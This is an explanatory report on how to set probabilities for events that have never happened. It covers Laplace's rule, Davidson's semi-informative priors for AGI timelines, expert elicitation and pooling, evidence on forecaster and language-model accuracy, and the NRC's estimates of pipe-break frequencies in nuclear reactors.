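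A stranger fault is that the answer depends on how the modeller divides up time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists studying a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other uses ten one-year trials and gets 48%. They have the same data but unknowingly started from different priors. Before any observations, the first method gave a decade without earthquakes a probability of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11.

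Sevilla and Erdil looked for a prior on λ that stays the same when the unit changes from years to months or days. Only a density proportional to 1/λ does so. After S events in T years, it gives this chance of t more years without one:

(1 + t/T)⁻ˢ

When S is 0, the chance of a quiet period is 1, so the shock can never happen. They therefore recommend adding one imaginary event, which changes this chance to 1/(1 + t/T). This is the gamma-Poisson result with a = 1 and b = 0, and Laplace's rule also gives it as the trials become infinitely short. They reach the same formula from a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction based on computer programs.

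The repair removes the dependence on trials, which was already small for Taiwan's 44-year record, but not the dependence on the start date. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imaginary event makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the formula is unsuitable when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. For example, with a record of two years of peace, the formula gives an 88% chance of war in the next 15 years. In such cases they recommend putting background knowledge into the prior.

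### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a way to set a probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. AGI is a milestone, not a shock in the sense used here, but it poses the same problem because it had never happened. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into the research and that AGI has not arrived. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

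By the end of 2020, there had been 64 years of failure and 16 years remained, so Laplace's rule gives 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Even in 1956, people knew that ambitious research projects seldom succeed so quickly.

He replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/N, chosen from background knowledge. After n failures, the probability of success in the next trial is:

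1/(N + n/v)

Here v is the number of imaginary successes, which he calls virtual successes, and it controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 50 failures reduce it to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson considers the first of these changes much too large and the last much too small, so he uses values from 0.5 to 1. When v is 1, the chance of success in the next m trials is:

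m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300 and the start year is 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

#### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson used four reference classes to choose N and was frank that the argument from each was weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability per year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | most informative |
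| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

For the ambitious technologies, he listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. The list leaves out the fields that failed, so his cautious estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. The data on conjectures are the best of the four, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

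He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. This choice matters more than any other in the framework. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% at the top of the range and 1.5% at the bottom.

The failures matter much less. Sixty-four years without AGI reduce a yearly probability of 1/300 only to 1/364, and one of 1/1000 only to 1/1064. Within this framework, decades of failure therefore can't justify giving AGI by 2036 a probability far below 5%. Anyone who gives such a low number must have thought from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

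#### Start dates and kinds of trial

When the first-trial probability is low, the start date affects the result much less. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 4.8% instead of 4.2%. Counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, gives 2.3%. Counting from 5000 BC gives only 0.22%, but that gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a modern year of research. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the result is about 3%.

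A calendar year is also a crude measure of effort. Davidson's second kind of trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He sets its first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. Published AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, so more trials fit into each year, and the central estimate rises to 8%.

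Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single AI system. In 2020, the most expensive system was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, at about $4.6 million. Davidson considered scenarios in which spending reaches $100 million or $100 billion by 2036 and compute keeps getting cheaper. To set the first-trial probability, he either guessed how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research effort or used biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain over 30 years. The central estimate is 15%.

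| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial a 30% weight and reserved 10% for AGI being impossible. He then updated these weights on the fact that AGI had not yet been developed, which reduced the weight of methods that had given it a higher probability of arriving before 2020. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure fell to 1% with more sceptical inputs and rose to 18% with more aggressive ones.

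These numbers are based on data up to 2020 and, by design, not on what AI systems can do. Davidson noted that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. That drop reflects only five years passing without AGI, whereas models such as Kwa's depend on the kind of evidence that Davidson left out.

#### Criticisms and replies

Leaving out that evidence is the most serious limitation. In 2021, AI systems were clearly several years from AGI, so the framework's probabilities for the next few years were too high. Its probabilities would also not reflect a sudden improvement in AI systems. Davidson accepts this and presents the result as a starting point, to be adjusted for what is known about AI itself. The starting point matters less when the other evidence deserves more weight, and for AI that weight has grown since 2021.

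Research is also not a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success. AGI probably requires several advances, so it could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson tested versions in which several components all have to succeed. If the chance of success in the first century is held fixed, requiring two components raises the 4.2% to 5.4%, because it shifts probability from the early years to later ones. These versions assume nothing about how many components are still missing. If a modeller knows that three independent components are missing and applies Laplace's rule to each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%. The reply therefore works only for someone who doesn't know how far the research has progressed.

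A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the framework, calls the framework useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" and hence no sensible probability for one. The term "first-trial probability" does invite this objection, but in practice Davidson can get the number from a judgement about a longer period, since 1/300 a year is equivalent to a 25% chance within a century. A modeller who switched from years to months would choose a smaller first-trial probability to match the same judgement, and the forecast would hardly change. It is fair to doubt that anyone can judge the chance for a century, but asking for that chance is at least meaningful.

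Some critics worry that the same method would give a sizable probability to absurd events, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would differ, because no serious research field is looking for the stone, people have failed to find it for centuries, and it should be given a much higher probability of being impossible. This is reasonable, but it shows how much the answer depends on the person choosing the inputs. Sevilla and Erdil consider the approach solid where reference classes are available but would like a more rigorous argument for the number of virtual successes. For AGI, changing that number from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 4.2% estimate only to 3.6%.

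The framework has no track record either. Davidson suggested testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities would have matched what happened.

### Using a semi-informative prior for a shock

Davidson thinks the framework could also apply to political events, such as the United States losing its position as the strongest power. For a Taiwan war, suppose a modeller chooses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success. The chance of war in the next 15 years is then 9% if the count starts in 1979 and 13% if it starts in 2021. Laplace's rule gave 25% and 83%, so the choice of start date matters much less here.

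The dispute is now about the first-trial probability. If the modeller chooses 1/20 instead, the two figures are 19% and 42%, and with 1/500 both are about 3%. We can't tell from the record which value is right, because 44 years of peace would be unsurprising at 1/500 and not very surprising at 1/100. The record is evidence against 1/20, though, since a constant annual risk that high would give only a 10% chance of 44 years of peace.

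An international halt to AI training has an even shorter record. If the modeller starts with a first-trial probability of 1% a year and counts three years without a halt, the estimate falls only to 0.97%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which has to come from a comparison with other treaties or from expert judgement.

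## How are probabilities obtained from experts, and how accurate are they?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. Analysts have used it for reactor accidents and melting ice sheets. A modeller who wants a rate for an international halt to AI training has few other options, because there is almost no historical data.

### One elicitation from start to finish

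The modeller first defines the event precisely enough that a stranger could later judge whether it happened. For example, she might ask for the probability that, before the end of 2036, the United States and China both enforce a binding ban on training runs above a stated amount of compute for at least six months. A question about whether governments will "slow AI down" would be too vague.

She then chooses the experts. A halt involves arms control, Chinese politics, American law and AI engineering, and nobody knows all four well. In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Booker discusses the same problem for the failure of nuclear deterrence and recommends personal interviews, ideally with one interviewer who knows the subject and another who knows elicitation. Booker considers mailed questionnaires the setting most open to bias.

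The briefing covers the definition, the background facts and the usual errors, of which overconfidence is the best known. According to Booker, when experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, they tend to make it too narrow, sometimes by a factor of two or three. She also warns of wishful thinking, such as exaggerating the risk of nuclear war to support missile defence. A campaigner for an AI treaty or an employee of an AI company could have a similar bias.

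Next, each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it, before hearing anyone else's. The modeller checks each expert's answers for contradictions. In one of Booker's examples, an expert gives an event a probability of 0.05 and later gives a probability of 0.90 that it won't happen. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again in private, and the modeller combines the second set of answers. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, adds a last step in which the experts see the combined result and can ask for changes.

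The simulation also needs the length of the halt, and a single best guess is not enough. Suppose an expert thinks a halt is as likely to last more than 12 months as less. To find her lower quartile, the interviewer asks her to choose a point below 12 months so that she would be equally happy to bet £10 on the halt ending before that point or between that point and 12 months. She chooses 6 months, and the same method gives an upper quartile of 24 months. Dstl considers questions like these more informative than asking for the lowest, most likely and highest values, and almost as quick. Modellers usually build triangular distributions like Kwa's from those three values.

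Software then fits a curve to the expert's answers. A lognormal curve matches all three exactly and gives a 5% chance that the halt lasts more than 65 months. A log Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom also matches them exactly, but gives a 5% chance that the halt lasts more than 101 months. Her answers aren't enough to determine which curve is right, and asking her directly about the extremes may not help, because people judge them poorly. Dstl recommends showing the expert the ends of the fitted curve and asking why the true value is unlikely to lie beyond them.

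The evidence that people judge medians and proportions well also comes from easier tasks. In one experiment that Dstl describes, people looked for a few seconds at a grid of 400 red and blue squares and estimated the share that was red. Their average estimate was usually within 5% of the truth. People estimating the probability of an AI treaty have no sample of such treaties to look at.

### Four protocols

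Analysts have standardised these steps in several ways.

| Protocol | Contact between the experts | Source of the final number |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds, with a summary of everyone's answers after each | Usually the median or mean of the last round |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | A meeting after private judgements | One distribution that the group agrees on with a facilitator |
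| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Discussion between two private estimates | Usually the plain average of the second estimates |
| Cooke's classical model | Often none, though a meeting is possible | An average weighted by performance on test questions |

Delphi's anonymity stops a senior person from dominating, but it slows argument. SHELF produces a distribution that the group has examined together, but some members may agree only to be agreeable. IDEA keeps the discussion but lets experts still disagree afterwards. Only the classical model requires measuring how well each expert handles uncertainty, and a modeller could add the test questions it uses for this to an IDEA exercise.

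Discussion doesn't always bring forecasts closer together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, generalists who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate, with incentives to persuade, hardly changed either group's views. The specialists remained more pessimistic, particularly about AI.

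### How Cooke scores experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the classical model of expert judgment in the 1980s. Experts answer the questions that the modeller cares about, along with about ten or more test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. A test question for an expert on AI policy might be how many AI bills American states passed last year. For each quantity, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

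These percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the formula that compares these shares, pᵢ, with the shares that actually occur, sᵢ, over N questions:

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

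The result is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The analyst converts it into an accuracy score, the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. With many questions, the analyst can calculate this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Two hypothetical experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten questions. Five of the true answers fall in each of Anna's two middle intervals, so the formula gives 2.1 and her accuracy score is 0.55. For Ben, three true answers fall below his 5th percentile, two in each middle interval and three above his 95th percentile, so the formula gives 15.0 and his score is 0.0018.

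Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If Ben's ranges are half as wide as Anna's, his information score is roughly twice hers, but her weight is still about 150 times his. An expert whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the test questions.

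Differences as large as Anna and Ben's are normal. Across 49 studies, only 140 of 530 experts gave percentiles that would pass a conventional 5% significance test, and the best and worst accuracy scores in a panel usually differed by a factor of at least 10,000. In Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, Cooke writes that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

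### Does the weighting help?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, checked the method on those 49 studies, which had 580 test questions and included subjects such as volcanoes, food-borne disease, terrorism and geopolitics. For each study, they calculated the weights from about 80% of the test questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they averaged the scores over all 45 ways to hold back two.

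Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be less than one in five million. Performance weighting's combined score for accuracy and information was typically 1.63 times that of equal weighting. The gain came from narrower ranges, since its average accuracy score was a little lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting.

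In a second test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether the experts differed in skill or only in luck. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If the experts differed only in luck, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels, but 20 did. By the same calculation, luck may still be enough to explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies, where there would be no differences in skill for performance weights to reflect.

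Cooke and colleagues claim that their weighted method reduced prediction error by 65% compared with averaging the experts' medians. But in their calculation, the simple average's errors were 1.65 times as large, so the weighted method cut them by 39%. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the split. The tests therefore support weighting experts more than they support any particular set of weights. They also come from the method's inventor and his collaborators.

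*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015) objects to the use of test questions with known answers. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarises the dispute. Bolger and Rowe think such questions mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little could outrank an overconfident person who knows a lot. They see no reason to expect the ranking to carry over to the real question. Cooke replies that calibration is what he means to measure, and that there is no reason to think it fails to carry over.

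Cooke has the stronger argument for quantities such as the length of a chip blockade, where the expert gives percentiles just as in the test. His reply is weaker for the probability of the blockade. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about one of ten true answers should fall outside them. Ten questions are enough to show that Ben's ranges are poorly calibrated, but they can't show whether an expert's 1% should have been 0.1%. Even with a hundred independent events that each had a true probability of 1%, there would be a 37% chance that none occurred.

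### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of a chip cut-off at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their arithmetic mean is 3.7%. The alternative is to average their odds, which are p/(1 − p), by multiplying the three together and taking the cube root:

(0.00100 × 0.0101 × 0.111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104

Odds of 0.0104 correspond to a probability of about 1.0%. Most of the arithmetic mean comes from the expert who said 10%, while a tenfold disagreement in either direction changes the geometric mean by nearly the same factor.

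The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three experts understands the situation and the modeller has no idea which. There is then a one-third chance that the rate is 10%, which alone adds 3.3 percentage points to the mean. The geometric mean is more defensible if the experts have the same information and a similar view of the world, and their answers differ because people are bad at translating vague beliefs into small numbers.

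Another advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether the modeller updates the experts' estimates before or after pooling them. If all three experts learn something that multiplies the odds of a cut-off by five, the geometric mean gives 4.9% either way, while the arithmetic mean gives 13.7% if she updates first and 16.1% if she pools first. But a single expert who says zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others say. Changing the lowest estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001% cuts the geometric mean to 0.1% and leaves the arithmetic mean at 3.7%.

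A modeller can pick one expert at random at the start of each simulation run and use that expert's rate throughout, instead of averaging the experts' rates beforehand.

| Method | Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, arithmetic mean | 3.7% | 31% |
| One expert's rate per run | 3.7% | 25% |
| Fixed rate, geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 10% |

The method in the middle row is the best default for shocks, since experts on war or AI law usually disagree because they hold different theories. It also keeps their disagreement in the results, for the same reason, explained earlier, that an uncertain rate should be drawn only once.

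A further adjustment, called extremising, pushes a pooled probability away from 50% and has done well in forecasting tournaments. The rationale is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so the group should be more confident than its average member. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that extremised judgements from small teams of superforecasters were the best in a large tournament sponsored by American intelligence. For a rare shock, though, extremising can make the estimate much worse. Raising the odds to the power 1.5, for example, turns 1% into 0.1%, and success on ordinary political questions is weak evidence for a tenfold cut.

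The modeller should combine experts' estimates of a shock's size or duration by averaging their probability distributions, not the endpoints of their ranges. If one expert's 90% range for a delay is 0 to 1 year and another's is 10 to 11 years, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6 years, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake. Averaging the distributions instead means that half the simulation runs draw from each expert's distribution.

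Averaging experts' best guesses can also be inaccurate. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the correct answer was 200. Pooling their distributions instead gave medians close to 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that errors in best guesses are so prone to extreme outliers that adding experts can make the average worse. Outliers can distort an average of delays in years more than an average of probabilities, because delays, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

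A modeller may also want to combine her own opinion with the experts'. *Assessing Risks Through the Determination of Rare Event Probabilities* (Sampson and Smith, 1982) presents an information-theoretic method for this and applies it to spills from gas tankers and to reactor meltdowns caused by earthquakes. Such events might happen at several sites, which may depend on one another. The paper also covers how to reconcile conflicting expert judgements. In general, an information-theoretic merger chooses the distribution closest to the decision maker's own that agrees with the experts' judgements.

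Sampson and Smith found that the decision maker's viewpoint stops mattering in the limiting case of exceptionally rare events. A simpler example than theirs suggests why. Suppose experts give each of two sites a 10% chance of an accident. A decision maker who thinks the sites are independent gets a 19% chance of at least one accident. One who thinks that an accident at one site multiplies the odds at the other by five gets 17%. If the experts say 0.1% instead, both get 0.20%, because double accidents are now too rare to affect the total. But this holds only if the assumed link between the sites is moderate. A decision maker who thinks the accidents always happen together gets 0.1%, half as much. When the decision maker's view doesn't matter, the result depends entirely on the experts' probabilities, so merging them can't correct the experts' errors.

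### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format in which people give a small probability can affect the result more than any pooling rule. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of low-probability events and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. No new evidence about extinction had come out between the surveys, so most of the difference must come from how the question was asked.

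However, the survey changed two things at once. One participant in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggests that the examples, rather than the format, may explain the drop, because people who have just read about one-in-a-million events may choose a number near that. Examples could also raise estimates. The institute's reading material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were exactly 5%. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the specialists mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the survey did not test that group.

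Readers also react to format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". People might therefore choose a smaller number in the "1 in X" format to express the same level of worry, although this could hardly account for a factor of a million. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people often treat a very small chance as zero, and it lists better ways to elicit low probabilities among its research goals.

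Booker advises asking for probabilities only if the expert is used to them, and otherwise suggests betting odds, rankings or comparisons. For a shock, the modeller could ask whether a chip cut-off is more or less likely than an event with a known frequency, then try more common or rarer events until the expert can't choose. She could also ask for a probability directly and show the expert any conflict between the two answers. If they still differ by a factor of a hundred, she should run the simulation with both.

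### The record on AI milestones

Some of the tournament's questions about AI have now resolved, and both the superforecasters and the specialists expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, a partly machine-written reference, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in 2025. Across the AI outcomes that occurred, the same reference reports an average probability of 9.7% from the superforecasters and 24.6% from the specialists.

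The wiki also describes the specialists as 2.5 times more accurate. That figure seems to be one average divided by the other, which doesn't measure accuracy. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and lower scores are better. For an event that happened, a forecast of 9.7% scores 0.82 and one of 24.6% scores 0.57. The averages also cover only events that happened, so they don't show how often the specialists expected advances that never came.

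The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results also suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its expert panel, surveyed that spring, gave 2050 as the median year for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. That forecast will take a long time to resolve.

These misses are poor evidence of how well experts forecast shocks. Results on several AI benchmarks beat expectations largely because the whole field moved faster than forecasters thought, so they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Forecasters who extended the trend boldly also did better on these questions. Such a forecaster could have predicted AI's Mathematical Olympiad results very well and still be a bad judge of the chance of a war that breaks the trend.

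Long-range political forecasts are a closer comparison. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. A modeller estimating the rate of a Taiwan war should probably not assume that regional specialists will do better than careful generalists.

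General forecasting skill seems to last. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that people with accurate records in a geopolitical tournament tended to stay accurate, which is a reason to listen to them about next year's elections and ceasefires. But tournaments need questions that resolve soon, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, acknowledge that the format is poorly suited to extreme events with slow feedback. Rae and Alexander are more pessimistic. They think expertise of every kind is weakest where there is little relevant history and people don't understand the causes, both of which are largely true of an AI treaty.

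*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb et al., 2023) argues that forecasting tournaments can't help assess extreme risks at all, because a yes-or-no probability leaves out how bad the event will be. This is a fair warning for simulations, where a few very long delays may dominate the average. But it doesn't make the yes-or-no probability worthless, since anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a rare disaster is judging its probability, at least tacitly.

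### Language models as forecasters

A modeller could cheaply collect hundreds of probabilities from a language model in an afternoon. Their accuracy is harder to test, because the model may have seen the answers to old questions in its training data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) therefore introduced ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about the future. The paper describes an early experiment in which a group of language models rivalled a human crowd, but on too few questions for a firm conclusion. More capable models have since tended to forecast better on yes-or-no questions.

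That pattern can reverse when a fast-growing trend breaks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (May 2026) tested up to 30 models on forecasts of this kind, starting with a strategy game in which computer players build empires and sometimes lose them. Each model read a report on a game and gave five percentiles for quantities such as a player's treasury or territory at various later turns. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and the quality of its forecasts, which is positive if more capable models do better, was +0.67 for the nearest turn and −0.42 for the furthest.

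To find the cause, they generated artificial epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until an intervention makes them fall. They gave the models 60 steps of growth as unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 when the growth was linear and the drops had the same structure, so a sudden drop was not enough to cause the failure. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised their 90th percentiles far above what happened after the intervention but hardly changed their 10th percentiles.

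Real data gave similar results. For 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine, the correlation fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. It was also negative for Covid-19, for house prices before the 2008 crash and for hyperinflation, although Merrill and colleagues chose those three because the trend was known to have broken. Influenza, which overshoots less, did not show this effect.

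Telling the models what the numbers represented helped only sometimes. It changed the Covid-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39 but did not help with hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, producing medians about seven million times too high. Greater capability made the problem worse within the range tested, but companies have since released stronger models, so the result may not hold for today's best systems.

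The usual scoring would have hidden this. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45, because a Brier score at a single threshold doesn't measure how far an upper percentile overshoots. A good ranking on a yes-or-no benchmark is therefore no reason to trust a language model's full range of dates for an AI milestone, where compute is growing exponentially and a war or a ban could stop that growth. It is safer to ask the language model separately for the yearly probability of a war and have the simulation calculate how the war would change the dates. That probability still needs checking against human estimates, since the study's yes-or-no questions were about the games' treasuries and cities, not events that have never happened.

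## How have nuclear safety and climate models set such probabilities?

Reactor engineers, volcanologists and climate economists have put expert judgements about unprecedented events into simulations. Their work shows how much of an estimate of a small probability can come from data and how much has to be guessed.

### A pipe that has never broken

A reactor's core overheats if it loses its cooling water. American rules therefore require emergency cooling that could cope with the worst pipe break imaginable, in which the largest pipe in the cooling system snaps right through in an instant. In most pressurised-water reactors, the commoner of the two main American types, that pipe is about 30 inches across. Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, found no record of such a break in more than 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation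 worldwide. (One reactor running for one year is a reactor-year.)

With one imaginary event added, this record gives a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700. Weaver and colleagues argue that regulators should drop the requirement because the true probability is far below 1 in 100,000 a year, a common threshold for treating an accident as not credible. They may be right, but the record is too short to show it. The rule of three would require 300,000 reactor-years without a pipe break. The rest of their case depends on physics. The steel in these pipes is ductile, so cracks tend to grow slowly and leak before the pipe fails.

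That behaviour lets engineers split the break into a step that has happened and a step that has not:

frequency of breaks = frequency of leaks × probability that a leak becomes a break

Engineers can estimate how often pipes break by multiplying the frequency of leaks, which they can count, by the probability that a leak becomes a break. A 1999 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set that probability at 2.5/D, where D is the pipe's diameter in millimetres. A leak in a 100 mm pipe has a 2.5% chance of becoming a break, so if such pipes leaked once in 1,000 reactor-years, they would break once in 40,000. For pipes wider than 250 mm, the formula gives less than 1%, but the study used 1% to be cautious.

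The method misses any break that doesn't start with a leak. In 1986, an 18-inch water pipe at the Surry plant in Virginia burst and killed four workers. The pipe was outside the reactor's primary cooling system, and corrosion had thinned its wall from half an inch to as little as a twentieth of an inch. Hydrogen explosions have broken pipes at plants in Japan and Germany, also without a warning leak. The 2.5/D formula has a narrower basis too, since it was developed for cracks caused by metal fatigue.

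Earlier analysts didn't even have leaks to count. The first big American reactor safety study came out in 1975, when there were fewer than 200 reactor-years of experience, so it used failures of oil and gas pipelines as its reference class. It put the probability of a large break at 3 in 10,000 a year. The 1999 figure was about 80 times lower for pressurised-water reactors and about 12 times lower for boiling-water reactors, the other main type. The 1975 analysts knew that pipelines were a poor match and that their estimate was probably too high, but they had nothing better.

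### Twelve experts and a set of ratios

In 2003 the NRC was considering basing the cooling rules on a smaller break, and it needed a frequency for breaks of every size up to the largest. It convened twelve specialists, each with at least 25 years of relevant experience, from an initial pool of 55. The NRC published the results in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), usually known as NUREG-1829.

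The NRC asked the experts to compare how likely large pipes were to break in different situations, instead of asking directly how often they break. Four of the experts first calculated frequencies for a few precisely described situations, called base cases, using either operating records or models of how cracks grow. Each expert then chose a base case and estimated how many times more or less likely a break would be with a different pipe, material or type of corrosion. For every ratio, they gave a middle value and the bounds of a 90% range. The analysts multiplied the ratios by the base-case frequencies and added up the results for each expert.

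The NRC reasoned that engineers can compare two pipes more easily than they can judge a frequency of one in a million. In a training exercise, the experts and some of the organisers answered questions about chronic illness among American men. Their 90% ranges contained the true rate 61% of the time, and the true ratio between two age groups about 71% of the time. This offers some support for the NRC's reasoning, although the two kinds of question may have differed in difficulty. Even 71% is well short of 90%, so the NRC widened the ranges of the experts whose ranges were narrowest.

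These are the pooled results for pressurised-water reactors, per reactor per year:

| Break wider than | Median | Mean | 95th percentile divided by 5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 1 in 260 | 1 in 140 | 33 |
| 3 inches | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 290 |
| 7 inches | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 630,000 | 440 |
| 14 inches | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 5 million | 1,400 |
| 31 inches | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 34 million | 2,300 |

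The experts became less certain and disagreed more with one another the further they had to extrapolate from real failures. They mostly agreed about which kinds of damage mattered, but the confidence bounds around their pooled figures spanned up to three orders of magnitude.

Operating records provide a check on the experts' estimates for the smallest breaks. For boiling-water reactors, the experts' mean was 6.5 per 10,000 years and the observed rate was 5.5. For pressurised-water reactors, their mean was about twice the observed rate. It was nearly five times as high if breaks in the thin tubes of steam generators are left out, because the experts expected a recently discovered form of corrosion to cause more failures. This agreement is reassuring, but the experts had seen the records, and agreement on the smallest breaks is little evidence that their estimates for a 31-inch break are accurate.

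The pooling method affected the results more than any other choice the NRC tested. The table uses geometric means, and arithmetic means are considerably higher. The NRC declined to recommend one set of numbers for every purpose. Its staff started from a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year when choosing the new maximum break size. Interpolating between the means in the table gives a break of about 3.6 inches at that frequency. If a different pooling method made every frequency ten times higher, the break would be about 8.2 inches.

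According to the NRC's *Increased Enrichment of Conventional and Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs for Light-Water Reactors* (2025), its staff started from conservative versions of the results and also considered the layout of the pipes, operating experience and the stability of the rules. The NRC dropped the new rule in 2012 but has since revived it as a proposal that would require each plant to show that the generic figures apply to it.

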